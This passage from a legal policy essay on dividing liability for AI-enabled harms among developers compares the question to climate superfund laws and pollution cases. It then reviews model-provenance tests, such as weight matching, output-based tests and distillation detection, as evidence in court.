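Supporters of climate laws also point out that others pay if past contributors do not. Rothschild (2026), a legal scholar who defends these laws, notes that states and ordinary taxpayers currently bear the enormous cost of adapting to climate change. According to Mother Jones' *Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back* (2026), the sponsor of Minnesota's bill expects costs of $20 billion or more by 2040, about a third of the state's current budget. Someone will bear these costs,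 like the victims' losses in year 4, whether or not a legislature identifies who caused them.

### Old emissions and the starting date

Governments faced the same choice in 1997 while negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Brazil proposed that these countries should together cut emissions to 30 per cent below the 1990 level by 2020. Each country's share of the cut would depend on how much its past emissions had warmed the planet, so countries that industrialised early, such as Britain, would have had to do more.

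If one country has emitted 10 million tonnes a year for 100 years and another has emitted the same amount each year for 20, each is responsible for half of present emissions. The older emitter is responsible for 83 per cent of cumulative emissions (1,000 million of 1,200 million tonnes). But if the record begins only 20 years ago, the shares are equal again.

The negotiators did not adopt Brazil's formula. They bargained over a target for each country, usually expressed as a percentage of its emissions in 1990. Scientists kept calculating national contributions for years, and their results varied with the starting date, the gases included and whether they counted deforestation.

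New York and Vermont later wrote the historical approach into law for companies.

| | New York | Vermont |
|---|---|---|
| Covered years | 2000 to 2024 | 1995 to 2024 |
| Who pays | Companies responsible for more than 1 billion tons | Companies responsible for more than 1 billion metric tons |
| Total | $75 billion over 25 years | The cost to Vermont, as the state treasurer calculates it |
| Position in late 2026 | Two federal judges struck it down, and the state has appealed | In force while a court considers a challenge |

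Both laws count more than a company's emissions in the state. The New York State Senate's *Section 76-0101* (2025) includes fuel that a company extracted or refined anywhere in the world. The bill's sponsor estimated what companies would owe for their emissions. Green Energy Times' *New York Joins Vermont with Climate Change Superfund Bill* (2025) lists her estimates of $644 million for Saudi Aramco, $222 million for Exxon Mobil, $100 million for Lukoil and $89 million for ConocoPhillips. These are probably annual sums, since the law's total of $75 billion over 25 years is $3 billion a year.

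New York's law fixed the total and divided it among the large companies, so they would also pay for damage caused by small emitters and by companies that no longer exist. Vermont's appears to compare each company's emissions with all the emissions from fuel extracted or refined in the period. If so, the state itself bears the shares of those small emitters and defunct companies.

The Vermont law also handles two kinds of overlap that occur among AI developers. When one company refines oil that another extracted, the state can reduce the refiner's bill if it has already counted the same oil against the extractor. A company that owns at least 10 per cent of another must add a matching share of that firm's emissions to its own. If AI law had the same rule and D owned 20 per cent of B, a fifth of B's 30 capability points would count against D, which would otherwise have no connection to the loss.

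Neither New York nor Vermont found an obviously correct starting date. According to the law firm Manko, Gold, Katcher & Fox's *Report on New York's Climate Superfund Law*, amendments in February 2025 moved the end of the covered period from 2018 to 2024. The Vermont Senate's *S.259* (2024) originally covered 2000 to 2019, and the legislature widened that by five years at each end. Bills listed by the law firm Pillsbury cover 2000 to 2018 in Hawaii and 1995 to 2024 in Maine.

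A small change in the record's start date can matter more for AI developers than for oil companies, because AI developers' important contributions are few and sudden. On the simple count of capability points, A owes $40 billion and B and C owe $30 billion each. If the record began in year 1 instead of year 0, it would leave out A's method, and B and C would owe $50 billion each.

### When a firm should have known

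A starting date is easier to defend if it marks when firms should have understood the danger. The legislative findings in the New York State Senate's *S. 2129--B* justify starting in 2000 on the grounds that climate science was well established by then and "no reasonable corporate actor" could have failed to expect regulation. They also give the more practical reason that good data exist for the years since 2000.

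The Higher Regional Court in Hamm, Germany, chose a date about 35 years earlier for much the same danger. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer from Huaraz in Peru, lives below a glacial lake that melting ice has enlarged. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE, asking it to pay part of the cost of protecting his house from a flood, in proportion to its share of the world's emissions. *Klimaklage RWE* (Klein, 2025) puts that share at about 0.4 per cent.

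The court dismissed the claim on 28 May 2025. Particle News' *German Court Rejects Peruvian Farmer's Claim but Affirms Major Emitters' Liability* reports that the judges found only a 1 per cent chance that a flood would reach the claimant's house within 30 years. But they explained at length that a large emitter could be liable in principle. According to Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025), they held that an ideally informed observer in RWE's position could have foreseen global warming by the mid-1960s. They also rejected the argument that RWE's contribution was too small to count. A 0.4 per cent share of the $100 billion loss in year 4 would be $400 million.

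The two dates differ because the New York legislators asked when a company should have expected the law to change, while the German judges asked when the physical consequences became foreseeable. The judges asked this as part of deciding whether RWE's emissions were a close enough cause, and they did not have to find RWE careless. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* explains that the claim relied on a property rule in the German Civil Code, under which whoever disturbs a property has to pay to remove the disturbance regardless of fault. According to Particle News, official permits do not protect an emitter from its neighbours' claims, so showing that early work was lawful would not have been a complete defence in Hamm.

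Both questions have several possible answers for AI. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for much of 2019 because it feared misuse. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A record starting in either 2019 or 2023 would exclude the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, but include the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025.

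A general warning is weak evidence that a firm should have foreseen a particular harm. If A knew in year 0 only that capable models might someday be dangerous, it is in a much better position than B would be if B had watched its own model complete a simulated attack before release. The legal standard should still be what a competent developer could have discovered, as in Hamm. If only actual knowledge counted, a firm could delay its starting date by refusing to run tests.

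### Bills for past conduct

A date based on notice does not remove every objection to retroactive charges. A firm may have known that its work was dangerous but not that it would have to pay, and with earlier warning it could have bought insurance or raised its prices. One critic of Vermont's law argues in Mondaq's *Vermont Enacts a Climate Superfund Act* that a charge based on tonnes of fuel extracted is closer to a retroactive tax on production than to damages.

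American courts have allowed some laws that make companies pay for past activity. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that made mine operators compensate former miners with black lung disease, including miners who had left the industry before Congress acted. It reasoned that the law spread the cost to companies that had profited from the miners' work. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Court struck down a requirement that a company that had left the coal business in 1965 pay for retired miners' health care. Four justices thought that a law may go too far if it places a severe burden on a few firms that could not have anticipated it, and the burden is out of proportion to what they did. A fifth justice agreed with the result for a different reason.

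A statute passed in year 5 that charged A billions for a paper from year 0 would probably face a serious challenge under *Eastern Enterprises*. If the statute had existed in year 1, B and C could hardly object, because they released their models later. An ordinary negligence suit raises less of a problem, because the court judges each firm by the care it should have taken at the time.

A company can remain responsible for an activity after it stops. LaCapria's *ExxonMobil ordered to pay nearly $340 million over leaking oil sludge pits* reports a November 2026 ruling about a Louisiana site that Exxon's predecessor built around 1912 and stopped using in 1954. Exxon argued that some of the companies involved no longer existed and that it no longer owned the land. The judge still imposed penalties, although the plaintiffs expect an appeal. The sludge had stayed in the ground and was still leaking,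 much as B's weights would stay in circulation after B had closed.

The litigation over New York's climate law has not settled how far a legislature may charge companies for past conduct, because the judges have so far ruled on other grounds. Judge Brenda Sannes ruled against the state on 31 August 2026, and Judge P. Kevin Castel did so on 23 September. According to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions Striking Down New York’s Climate Change* (2026), both held that the federal Clean Air Act overrides the state law and that charging foreign producers would interfere with the federal government's conduct of foreign affairs. New York filed appeals on 23 October.

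New York argued that it was charging for past emissions, not limiting future ones. Sannes replied that this made no difference because interstate emissions remain a federal matter, according to Dechert's *New York Climate Superfund Law Struck Down As Federally Preempted* (2026). Mondaq's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026) notes that she did not decide whether the charges also violated the constitutional rules on due process, takings and excessive fines. Those claims bear most directly on fairness to companies that acted before the law existed.

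The US Supreme Court may settle the federal question first. On 5 October it heard *Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, in which a Colorado city and county want oil companies to pay for climate damage. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* reported that one justice had withdrawn, so the court could split 4–4 and leave in place a state ruling that lets the suit continue. *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) reported that the court had not decided the case as of 20 November. Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026) reported that Vermont's law remained in effect in the autumn.

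These rulings are a weak argument against a historical rule for AI, because Congress has passed no AI law resembling the Clean Air Act. Their reasoning about foreign producers could apply to AI more easily. If a state billed a Chinese laboratory for weights the laboratory had released in China, the laboratory could argue that the charge intruded on foreign policy, and American developers might have to cover its share.

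### A railway's share of a polluted site

In one pollution case, a judge worked out a share of liability from an incomplete record. Brown & Bryant, a pesticide distributor, contaminated the ground at its site in Arvin, California, over 28 years. Evans, writing in a Harvard law journal, describes how the company went bankrupt and left government agencies to clean up. The agencies spent millions and sued, among others, two railway companies that had leased Brown & Bryant a neighbouring strip of land.

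The agencies relied on the federal Superfund law of 1980. It makes the present owner of a contaminated site liable and also anyone who owned it when the dumping took place, so a company cannot escape by selling the land. Courts usually impose joint and several liability under it, but a defendant can pay less if it shows a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. The trial judge found one for the railways from three facts:

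- Their strip made up 19 per cent of the site's area.
- Brown & Bryant had leased it for 13 years, or 45 per cent of the time it operated there.
- Only two of the three main chemicals had come from the strip in amounts that mattered, and those two accounted for about 66 per cent of the contamination that needed cleaning up.

He multiplied these figures:

0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 = 0.056

That is about 6 per cent. To allow for error, the judge raised this by half, making the railways' share 9 per cent. In 2009 the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the result in *Burlington Northern and Santa Fe Railway Company v. United States*, although the evidence did not show exactly how much of each chemical had come from the strip. Justice Ginsburg dissented, partly because the judge had worked out the division himself without hearing the parties argue about it.

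Mugdan's *The Burlington Court's Flawed Arithmetic* (2010) criticised the equation, which does contain an error. Multiplying 19 per cent by 45 per cent gives the right share only if the whole site was in use for the whole period, but the strip was in use for less than half of it. If the site's area is 100 units, the main property was in use throughout and counts as 81, while the strip counts as 19 × 0.45, or 8.55. The strip's share is therefore 8.55 ÷ 89.55, or 9.5 per cent, rather than the judge's 8.6. After the adjustment for chemicals, the railways' share is 6.3 per cent instead of 5.6. The judge's allowance for error more than covered the difference.

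A court could follow *Burlington Northern* by using rough figures and adding a margin against the defendant. If it found A's share to be 21.7 per cent and added half as much again, A would owe $32.5 billion. But adding the same margin to every firm's share would charge the firms more than the total loss. The margin was possible in *Burlington Northern* because a bankrupt company was responsible for most of the contamination, and the railways' extra payment only reduced the public's bill.

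The case also shows that a fair historical share can leave the people who suffered the damage with most of the clean-up bill. The Supreme Court held that Shell, which had supplied some of the chemicals, was not liable. The railways owed $90,000 of every $1 million spent on the clean-up, and because Brown & Bryant was bankrupt, the government agencies had no other solvent defendant in the case to pay the rest.

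### Why ideas are harder to count than tonnes

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about the same amount whoever emits it. The court in Hamm relied on this, and in the passage Klein quotes, the judges describe the chain from emission to harm as almost linear, free of chance events and open to physical calculation. Vermont's officials can use standard factors from the US Environmental Protection Agency to convert a company's record of fuel extracted into tonnes of emissions, but there is no such factor for converting a research paper or a set of model weights into an amount of danger.

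Unlike a barrel of oil, a method also isn't used up. B, C and a hundred other firms can all use A's method, and A's contribution to each model is as large as if nobody else had used it. A total of these contributions across the industry would have no clear meaning, so a court can ask only what the method contributed to the model that caused the harm.

Later developers then improve what they borrow. In the worked example, half of the risk exists only because the work of all three firms was combined, so a single firm's part can't be looked up in a record the way the railways' acreage could. Chance also matters, because an attacker may choose C's model after a discussion on an internet forum, whereas the atmosphere absorbs carbon regardless of who emitted it.

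The largest difference is that a method can reduce the danger it helps to create. Power companies could use models trained with A's method to find and repair the flaws that C's model exploits, so the method might have lowered the total risk from attacks even while raising the risk from C's model. Burning coal also has benefits, but those come from the electricity, and the carbon dioxide does no comparable good. Courts do not normally subtract a product's benefits to other people from one victim's damages, but they do weigh those benefits when deciding whether conduct was careless.

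Even for emissions, a company's share depends on whether the law counts tonnes against the companies that produced the fuel or those that burned it. The American laws charge the company that extracted or refined the fuel, while Lliuya sued a company that burned it. The same tonne of coal could therefore count against the company that mined it under Vermont's law and against the company that burned it in a German court. A statute on AI would likewise have to choose between a developer that released weights and another that put them into a product. The comparison with emissions works best for weights, because a particular firm released them on a known date, and worst for methods.

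### Firms that still profit from early work

A published its method in year 0 and still has half the market in year 4. It seems natural to assign A a larger share of liability than a firm that did the same work and earned nothing from it. Rothschild describes the climate laws as charging the companies that profited most from fossil fuels, and the Supreme Court gave a similar reason for upholding a retroactive burden in its black lung decision.

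But most of A's profit in year 4 comes from its own customers, who did no harm. That profit may be due more to good service or cheap computing power than to a four-year-old method that A's competitors also use. If a court raised A's share because A was successful, it would be dividing the loss according to wealth. It would also have to reduce the share of a firm that had acted recklessly and lost money, which few victims would accept.

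A's profit is a better guide to how much it should pay when that profit came from the dangerous conduct itself. If A had seen C harvesting its answers and kept the accounts open for the fees, a court could reasonably make A give up those fees as well as pay its share. Otherwise, A's present income is more useful for deciding who should cover a share that another firm cannot pay.

### Rules that use both

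Legislators could combine the two approaches in several ways. The easiest to apply is a fixed window, like the covered years in the climate laws or the ARCH Act's five years for released weights. But a contribution just outside the window is not counted at all. If the record starts in year 1 instead of year 0, A saves $40 billion because of a publication date that it might have moved by a few months.

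A decay rate removes that sudden jump, but someone still has to pay for the part of an old contribution that fades. If the half-life only changes the proportions, B and C pay what A no longer owes. A legislature could instead spread the faded part across the present market. With a one-year half-life, 25 of the 100 capability points remain with the firms that added them, and everyone selling models in year 4 shares the charge for the other 75. That shared charge grows as the contributions age, so the liability increasingly resembles a tax on the industry.

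Liability for weights and for methods could also follow different rules. B and C would remain liable for the 60 points they added by training and altering weights, since a specific firm did each piece of work. The 40 points that came from A's method would be divided according to sales in year 4, on the theory that everybody now uses it. D would then owe $10 billion even if it didn't use the method. Charging only the firms that use it would correct this, but somebody would have to find out how D trains its models.

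The table shows what each firm would owe, in billions of dollars, if every firm could pay.

| Hybrid rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window that opens in year 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| One-year half-life, with the faded part spread by sales | 40 | 15 | 26.25 | 18.75 |
| History for weights, sales for methods | 20 | 34 | 36 | 10 |
| The same, but counting only sellers that use the method | 26.7 | 35.3 | 38 | 0 |

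A owes the $20 billion in the third row whether or not it wrote the paper. Any seller with half the market would owe the same, and A would owe nothing if it had left the business after publishing. This makes sense if society wants firms to share methods. It also fits the difference between ideas and tonnes, because it spreads liability for the part of the danger that nobody can trace and leaves the rest with identifiable firms.

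Even so, a court could not easily order D to pay damages for a loss it did not cause. Charging present sellers makes more sense if they pay before any harm occurs, as a kind of insurance premium. D would then have a reason to contribute, since the next attacker might use its model.

The federal Superfund programme has long used a rough combination of the two approaches. It makes those responsible for a contaminated site pay to clean it up, and taxes on chemicals and oil have helped pay for sites where no responsible party can. The American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL) contrasts the chemical tax, which was neither retroactive nor tied to any measure of damage, with New York's climate charges, which are entirely retroactive.

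In the worked example, the shares would follow the historical record and a fund would cover what C cannot pay. On the Shapley figures, C owes $46.7 billion and can pay only $5 billion, so the fund would need $41.7 billion to compensate the victims in full. To build that up over ten years, sellers would together have to contribute more than $4 billion a year, starting long before year 4.

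## Can a model's ancestry be proved in court?

A rule based on the historical record works only if someone can prove what went into C's model. C might admit that it started from B's weights and trained on A's answers, but it has reasons to deny both, because it broke A's terms of use and may have told investors that it trained the model itself.

A claimant must prove ancestry to the usual civil standard, more likely than not. To recover from B, the victims would have to show that C started from B's trained weights rather than random ones. If B paid the victims and then asked A to contribute, B would have to show that C both collected A's answers and trained on them, since a company might buy a rival's answers only to see how its own model compares. A claim based on A's paper would require proof that B used the method and learned it from A. A claimant who proved ancestry would still have to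 show that the inherited work contributed to the attack.

An expert would have to present any technical test of a model's ancestry. In American federal courts, the judge decides whether the expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear the testimony. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge can consider the method's known error rate and whether other scientists have tested and accepted it.

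### Comparing two sets of weights

A model's layers contain thousands of small computing units in an arbitrary order. If an engineer shuffled the units in a layer and rewired their connections to match, the model would give the same answers. If two models started from different random weights, similar units would therefore be in the same positions only by chance. But fine-tuning usually leaves each unit where it was.

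Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this fact to test whether two models have a common origin. Their program pairs the units of one model with the most similar units of the other, then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order:

*r* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ [*h* × (*h*² − 1)]

Here *h* is the number of units in the layer and *d* is the difference in position between the two units in a pair. With five units, a pairing that keeps every unit in place gives *r* = 1. If units 1 to 5 pair with units 3, 5, 1, 2 and 4, the squared differences add up to 22 and *r* is −0.1, about what chance would produce. Real layers have so many units that chance almost never produces a high score. The researchers combine the layers' scores into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well.

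The researchers tried the test on 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the test found all 69, with p-values close to the smallest number a computer can store. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that a leaked model from the French company Mistral came from Llama 2.

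These p-values are exact only if nobody has tried to hide the copying. C could defeat the test by shuffling the model's units after fine-tuning, which would not hurt its performance. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which compares two sets of signals inside each model that any such shuffle should reorder in the same way. It also found every related pair, and it still worked when they replaced the main processing block in any one of 32 layers with one trained from scratch.

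The second test has no guaranteed error rate, although its scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much like true p-values. When the researchers trained two nearly identical models from different random starts, one of the test's four readings was 0.027. A court using the common scientific threshold of 0.05 would have wrongly found the models related. Related pairs score so much lower that a court could use a far stricter threshold and still identify almost all of them.

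A match does not show who copied whom. If B and C had both started from a third company's open weights, their models would match even if C had never used B's release. Release dates and a comparison with the third company's model could rule this out. A negative result would not clear A either, because Zhu and colleagues count a model trained on another model's answers as independent.

In the worked example, B and C both published their weights, so the victims could run either test without anyone's permission. If C had kept its model closed, the victims would need a court order, and C would probably ask the judge to let only outside experts see the weights.

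### Questioning a closed model

Investigators who cannot get the weights can still query the model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same random prompts to a suspected parent, a suspected child and a set of unrelated "control" models, then counts how often the parent and each control produce the same next token as the child. Suppose C's model agrees with B's on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 900. The gap is about eight times the typical random variation, so the test would report that C's model comes from B's.

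The researchers ran the test on more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion weights. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the models that had a parent. When they named a suspected parent in advance, nearly all the reported matches were correct.

The probability that a particular accusation is true depends on these figures and also on how many of the suspect models are innocent. Suppose a test catches 85 per cent of derived models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If investigators screened 1,000 models, of which 20 came from B's, they would get 17 correct matches and about 10 false ones. So a match in a broad search should count for less than a match with a model that investigators already had other reason to suspect.

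Opposing counsel could easily attack the choice of controls in cross-examination. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls on their more varied set of models, fewer than 10 per cent of reported matches were correct. Random controls can mislead because a medical model, for example, will agree with any other medical model more often than with a general one. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that the company that made the derived model was not trying to evade the test.

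*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs no controls because it relies on the order in which the parent model saw its training text. Models retain later examples slightly better than earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle the text at random, so an unrelated model should show no trace of that order. If C's model predicts the later parts of B's training text better than the earlier parts, it almost certainly descends from B's.

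The researchers tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had at most about a 1 in 100 million chance of producing such a strong result. The three weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had badly damaged, which suggests that evading the test this way would also badly damage the model. The researchers also found strong evidence that the makers of one widely used Pythia model had trained it on a different version of the dataset from the one its documentation names, so a lineage record can be wrong even when nobody has a motive to lie.

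Checking whether two models behave alike is an unreliable test of ancestry, because models that different teams trained separately on similar data can resemble each other more than a parent model resembles its own descendant.

A related test needs only text that a model has written, which could help if investigators had an attacker's messages or code but did not know which model had produced them. About 320 tokens were enough with very small models, but the test failed once someone had fine-tuned the model on text amounting to 1 per cent of its original training data. It also requires repeating the end of the parent's training several times with the training text in a different order. A second version avoids the retraining but needs hundreds of thousands of tokens, far more than most attackers would leave.

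Kuditipudi and colleagues designed their tests for a developer who wants to catch a copier. In a damages case, B would want the opposite result, because a match helps the victims. B would be unlikely to volunteer the order of its training data, so the victims would need a court order. (The researchers suggest that a developer worried about secrecy could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.)

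### Naming the teacher

A model trained on another model's answers carries a fainter trace of its source than one built from copied weights. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, each on answers from one of five much larger models, then tried to identify the larger model from the copy's writing. Measuring how similar the texts were did little better than guessing, which would be right 20 per cent of the time. Their best method, which looked for recurring sequences of parts of speech, was right 51 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the task. That accuracy is much too low to decide a case worth billions, and the researchers call the method's practical value "a bit unclear".

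Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got far better results by also using an earlier version of the student. For each possible teacher, they measure how surprising its answers are to the student before and after the suspected training:

score = average surprise before − average surprise after

Surprise here is a number that falls as a model gives higher probabilities to the tokens in an answer. Suppose A's answers score 1.2 on B's original model and 0.9 on C's version, a drop of 0.3. If the score for D's answers falls only from 1.1 to 1.0, A is more likely than D to be the teacher. The method suits the worked example well because it requires an earlier version of C's model, and B has published those weights.

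In controlled experiments, the researchers trained 24 small student models on answers to mathematics questions and kept the 19 that improved. Their method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Without the earlier version for comparison, the same measure was right for only 2. The researchers also report near-perfect accuracy on publicly released models, including six that DeepSeek itself distilled from R1.

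The method assumes a single teacher in the last stage of training, but C might have used several, or followed the distillation with long reinforcement learning. If B had quietly trained on A's answers, they would already be less surprising to its original model, so the drop in surprise would be smaller. If D had trained on A's answers, D's writing might resemble A's too closely for the test to distinguish them. Opposing lawyers would also point out that one of the researchers works for OpenAI, which has accused a rival of distillation, although the team has published its code for others to check.

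Identifying the teacher would not show which of the student's abilities came from it. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) describes a way to trace individual sentences in a distilled model's reasoning by comparing the probabilities that the teacher and the original student would give each one. If these differ greatly, the sentence more likely comes from the model that gives it the higher probability. Applying this method to a record of the attack might show which steps C's model took the way A's model would. But the method requires probabilities from A's model as well as B's, and A would not want to supply them. Even a sentence that seems to come from A's model may be one that B's model could have written, only less often.

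A could also have marked its answers in advance. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text, such as a slight preference for certain words, which a student model may absorb. A fingerprint is a secret response that the developer trains into the weights and can trigger with a special prompt. Both have to be in place before anyone copies the model, so neither can help if the developer released it unmarked. Rawat and colleagues cite findings that later training often weakens or removes watermarks in distilled models, and Kuditipudi and colleagues cite similar findings about fine-tuning. Some of these techniques also work only while they are secret, so a developer that explained its method to the other side's experts in one lawsuit might be unable to use it in the next.

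| Test | What the victims would have to obtain | Effect of changes to the model after copying |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact test | Weights of both models | Survives long further training, but fails if someone shuffles the units |
| Zhu and colleagues, second test | Weights of both models | Survives shuffling and the retraining of a layer's main block, without a guaranteed error rate |
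| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and from controls | Usually survives ordinary fine-tuning; the researchers did not study deliberate disguise |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues, by questioning the model | Answers or probabilities from C's model, and the order of B's training data | Usually survives fine-tuning, except in some badly damaged models |
| Rawat and colleagues | Probabilities from C's model and B's original, and answers from A's | Reliable only for one teacher in the last stage of training |
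| Wadhwa and colleagues | Answers from C's model and from every possible teacher | Weak from the start, and further training may weaken it more |

### Logs, labels and licences

C's files, which should include its training code, datasets and records of payments for access to A's model, would settle most disputes about whether C used A's weights or outputs. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can order a reluctant company to produce them, though this is much harder if the company is abroad.

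Like the records behind Anthropic's complaint about Chinese laboratories, A's logs could also show that accounts linked to C had asked millions of questions. They could not show what C did with the answers. If the same answers turned up in C's training data, the proof would be nearly complete. If C had deleted the data, an expert could test whether C's model assigned higher probability to the answers in the logs than to other answers from A that C had never received.

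A would want to prove that C trained on its model's answers if it sued C for breach of contract, but would want to leave that in doubt if the victims sued A. After publicly accusing C of distillation, A would struggle to deny it convincingly a year later.

Public labels are a much less reliable source. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Beyond the source code*, reports that on 19 March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model to more than a million daily users without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model. By this account, an independent developer found the connection within hours in data that Cursor's servers sent back. A co-founder of Cursor admitted that the company should have disclosed the base model, and Moonshot described the arrangement as "an authorized commercial partnership".

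Nobody in that episode seems to have tried hard to hide anything, and the parties quickly agreed on the facts. But outsiders learned the model's ancestry only because of a detail that Cursor could easily have removed. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, which runs other developers' models on its own servers, so Cursor's users had no model file or licence to inspect. Fireworks would be a useful witness in a lawsuit, because it would know which model it had been running.

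Licence notices could also help prove ancestry, since many permissive licences require anyone who passes on a model to keep the original notice with it. Yuskeselieva cites an audit, published in February 2026, of 124,278 supply chains that link datasets, models and applications. It found that 95.8 per cent of the models whose makers had labelled them as permissively licensed lacked the required licence text, and only 5.75 per cent of applications kept a compliant notice from the model they used. A missing notice is therefore almost no evidence that a company trained its own model, but a notice that names a parent model is much stronger evidence of descent, because a company has little reason to credit a rival falsely.

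Developers also describe their models in documents called model cards. Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, found that these cards do not record parent models in a form that software can search. To find which medical models depended on one possibly contaminated image model, they had to read papers and technical reports by hand. They spent more than 60 hours and identified at least four such models.

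They proposed a standard machine-readable record for each model, listing the models and datasets behind it. Anyone could then follow the links in either direction, much as programmers trace the packages that software depends on. Their public collection held just over 50 records. The proposal relies on volunteers and does not try to make closed developers disclose anything, so C could have left B and A out of its record. A legal duty to file such a record before release would help more, because a false entry would then itself be evidence of wrongdoing.

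### A paper that everyone has read

None of these tests would show that B used A's method, because training with a method does not copy any of A's weights or sentences into B's model. If two laboratories use the same method but begin from different random starting weights, Zhu and colleagues' tests would correctly classify their models as independent.

B's code could show that B used the method, but not where B learned it. B's engineers might have read A's paper, a later paper that improved on it, or a textbook. B might have hired someone from A, or its engineers might have worked the method out after seeing what A's product could do, as several laboratories apparently did with reasoning models before DeepSeek published its method. Most of these routes lead back to A in some sense, but not all of them would make A's paper a cause of B's success.

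Copyright law lets a court infer copying when the plaintiff shows that the defendant had access to a work and then produced something very similar. That inference helps little here, because every developer had access to A's paper and any correct implementation of the same formula will look much the same.

The best evidence would be B's internal messages and experiment records from the weeks around the publication, especially if they showed that B had been failing at the same problem until then. But B would have a financial reason to offer such records, because under a rule that divides liability by contribution, the more B relied on A's paper, the smaller B's share. A court should therefore trust a message from year 1 much more than an engineer's recollection in year 5.

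### When the proof is missing

The victims may be unable to prove ancestry through no fault of their own. C might have deleted its data, or gone bankrupt and closed its servers. Ramakrishnan describes several ways courts ease the burden of proving causation in such cases. If a company failed to warn of a danger, for instance, many judges presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. He considers asbestos the most important example in practice. Workers with cancer could rarely meet the ordinary standard of proof against any one manufacturer, so courts radically changed that standard.

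According to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, judges who relax the rules when carelessness is clear are especially willing to do so if the plaintiff has gathered all the evidence reasonably available. Some go further and make the defendant disprove causation, as in the hotel pool case. Ramakrishnan speculates that under strict liability, where victims need not prove carelessness, judges might more readily dismiss cases with weak evidence of causation. If he is right, the ARCH Act could make ancestry harder to establish while removing the need to prove fault.

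The EU's new product liability directive deals with missing evidence more directly. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a causal link if technical complexity makes the link excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

Shifting the burden of proof is fairest when the defendant can get the evidence more easily than the victims can. For shared weights, B can, because it has its own weights and training records and could compare its model with C's published one. If the victims showed that C's model probably came from B's, a court could reasonably leave B to disprove it. But if C had kept its model closed and then destroyed it, B would have nothing to compare, and the presumption would penalize B for C's destruction of the evidence.

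A is less able to disprove a claim that C trained on its answers. A's logs show what it sent out, but C holds the record of what C trained on. A court could justifiably shift the burden of proof to A if A had kept no logs, or had noticed the suspicious accounts and ignored them, because A would then be partly responsible for the missing evidence. The court should not shift the burden when the claim concerns a published method. Nobody could prove that B had learned nothing from a paper the whole field had read, so presuming that B had learned from it would make the paper's author liable for any later model.

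The case for shifting the burden of proof is weakest in a contribution claim, where both sides are developers and the victims have already been paid. B released its weights to strangers and could have asked them to record what else they used. Under the Shapley shares, with C able to pay only $5 billion, B would pay $56.4 billion if A were also liable and $95 billion if it were not. If B can't prove A's part, B should bear the extra $38.6 billion.

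## What would each rule do to publishing, open release and security?

Any rule for dividing losses would change what developers do before a loss happens. If a court makes B pay an extra $38.6 billion because B cannot prove what C took from A, the next firm in B's position will keep better records or stop releasing its weights. No court has yet divided a catastrophic loss among AI developers, so the effects on A, B and C described here are predictions based on the example's invented risks. The measured evidence comes from other industries, mainly medical devices.

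### What each firm would expect to pay

In the example, a 10 per cent yearly chance of a $100 billion loss is an expected loss of $10 billion a year, which would be $6 billion lower without A's work. The table compares the expected loss that each firm's work adds with the increase in that firm's own expected bill, in billions of dollars a year. It uses the year 4 market, measures cumulative contribution by Shapley shares, and assumes for now that every firm can pay.

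| Firm and what it did | Loss added for the public | Bill by present market share | Bill by cumulative contribution | Bill if only the last developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published its method and sold answers | 6 | 3 | 2.2 | 0 |
| B released its weights | 8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| C released its model | 10 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 10 |

Under the market rule, A pays half of any loss. It would expect to pay $2 billion a year if it had contributed nothing and $5 billion as things are, so contributing costs it $3 billion a year. That is more than it would pay under the contribution rule, but only because A is large, since its share under the market rule doesn't depend on what it did. B has a tenth of the market and would pay a tenth of the loss its release adds. A laboratory that sold nothing could publish A's paper or release B's weights and pay nothing.

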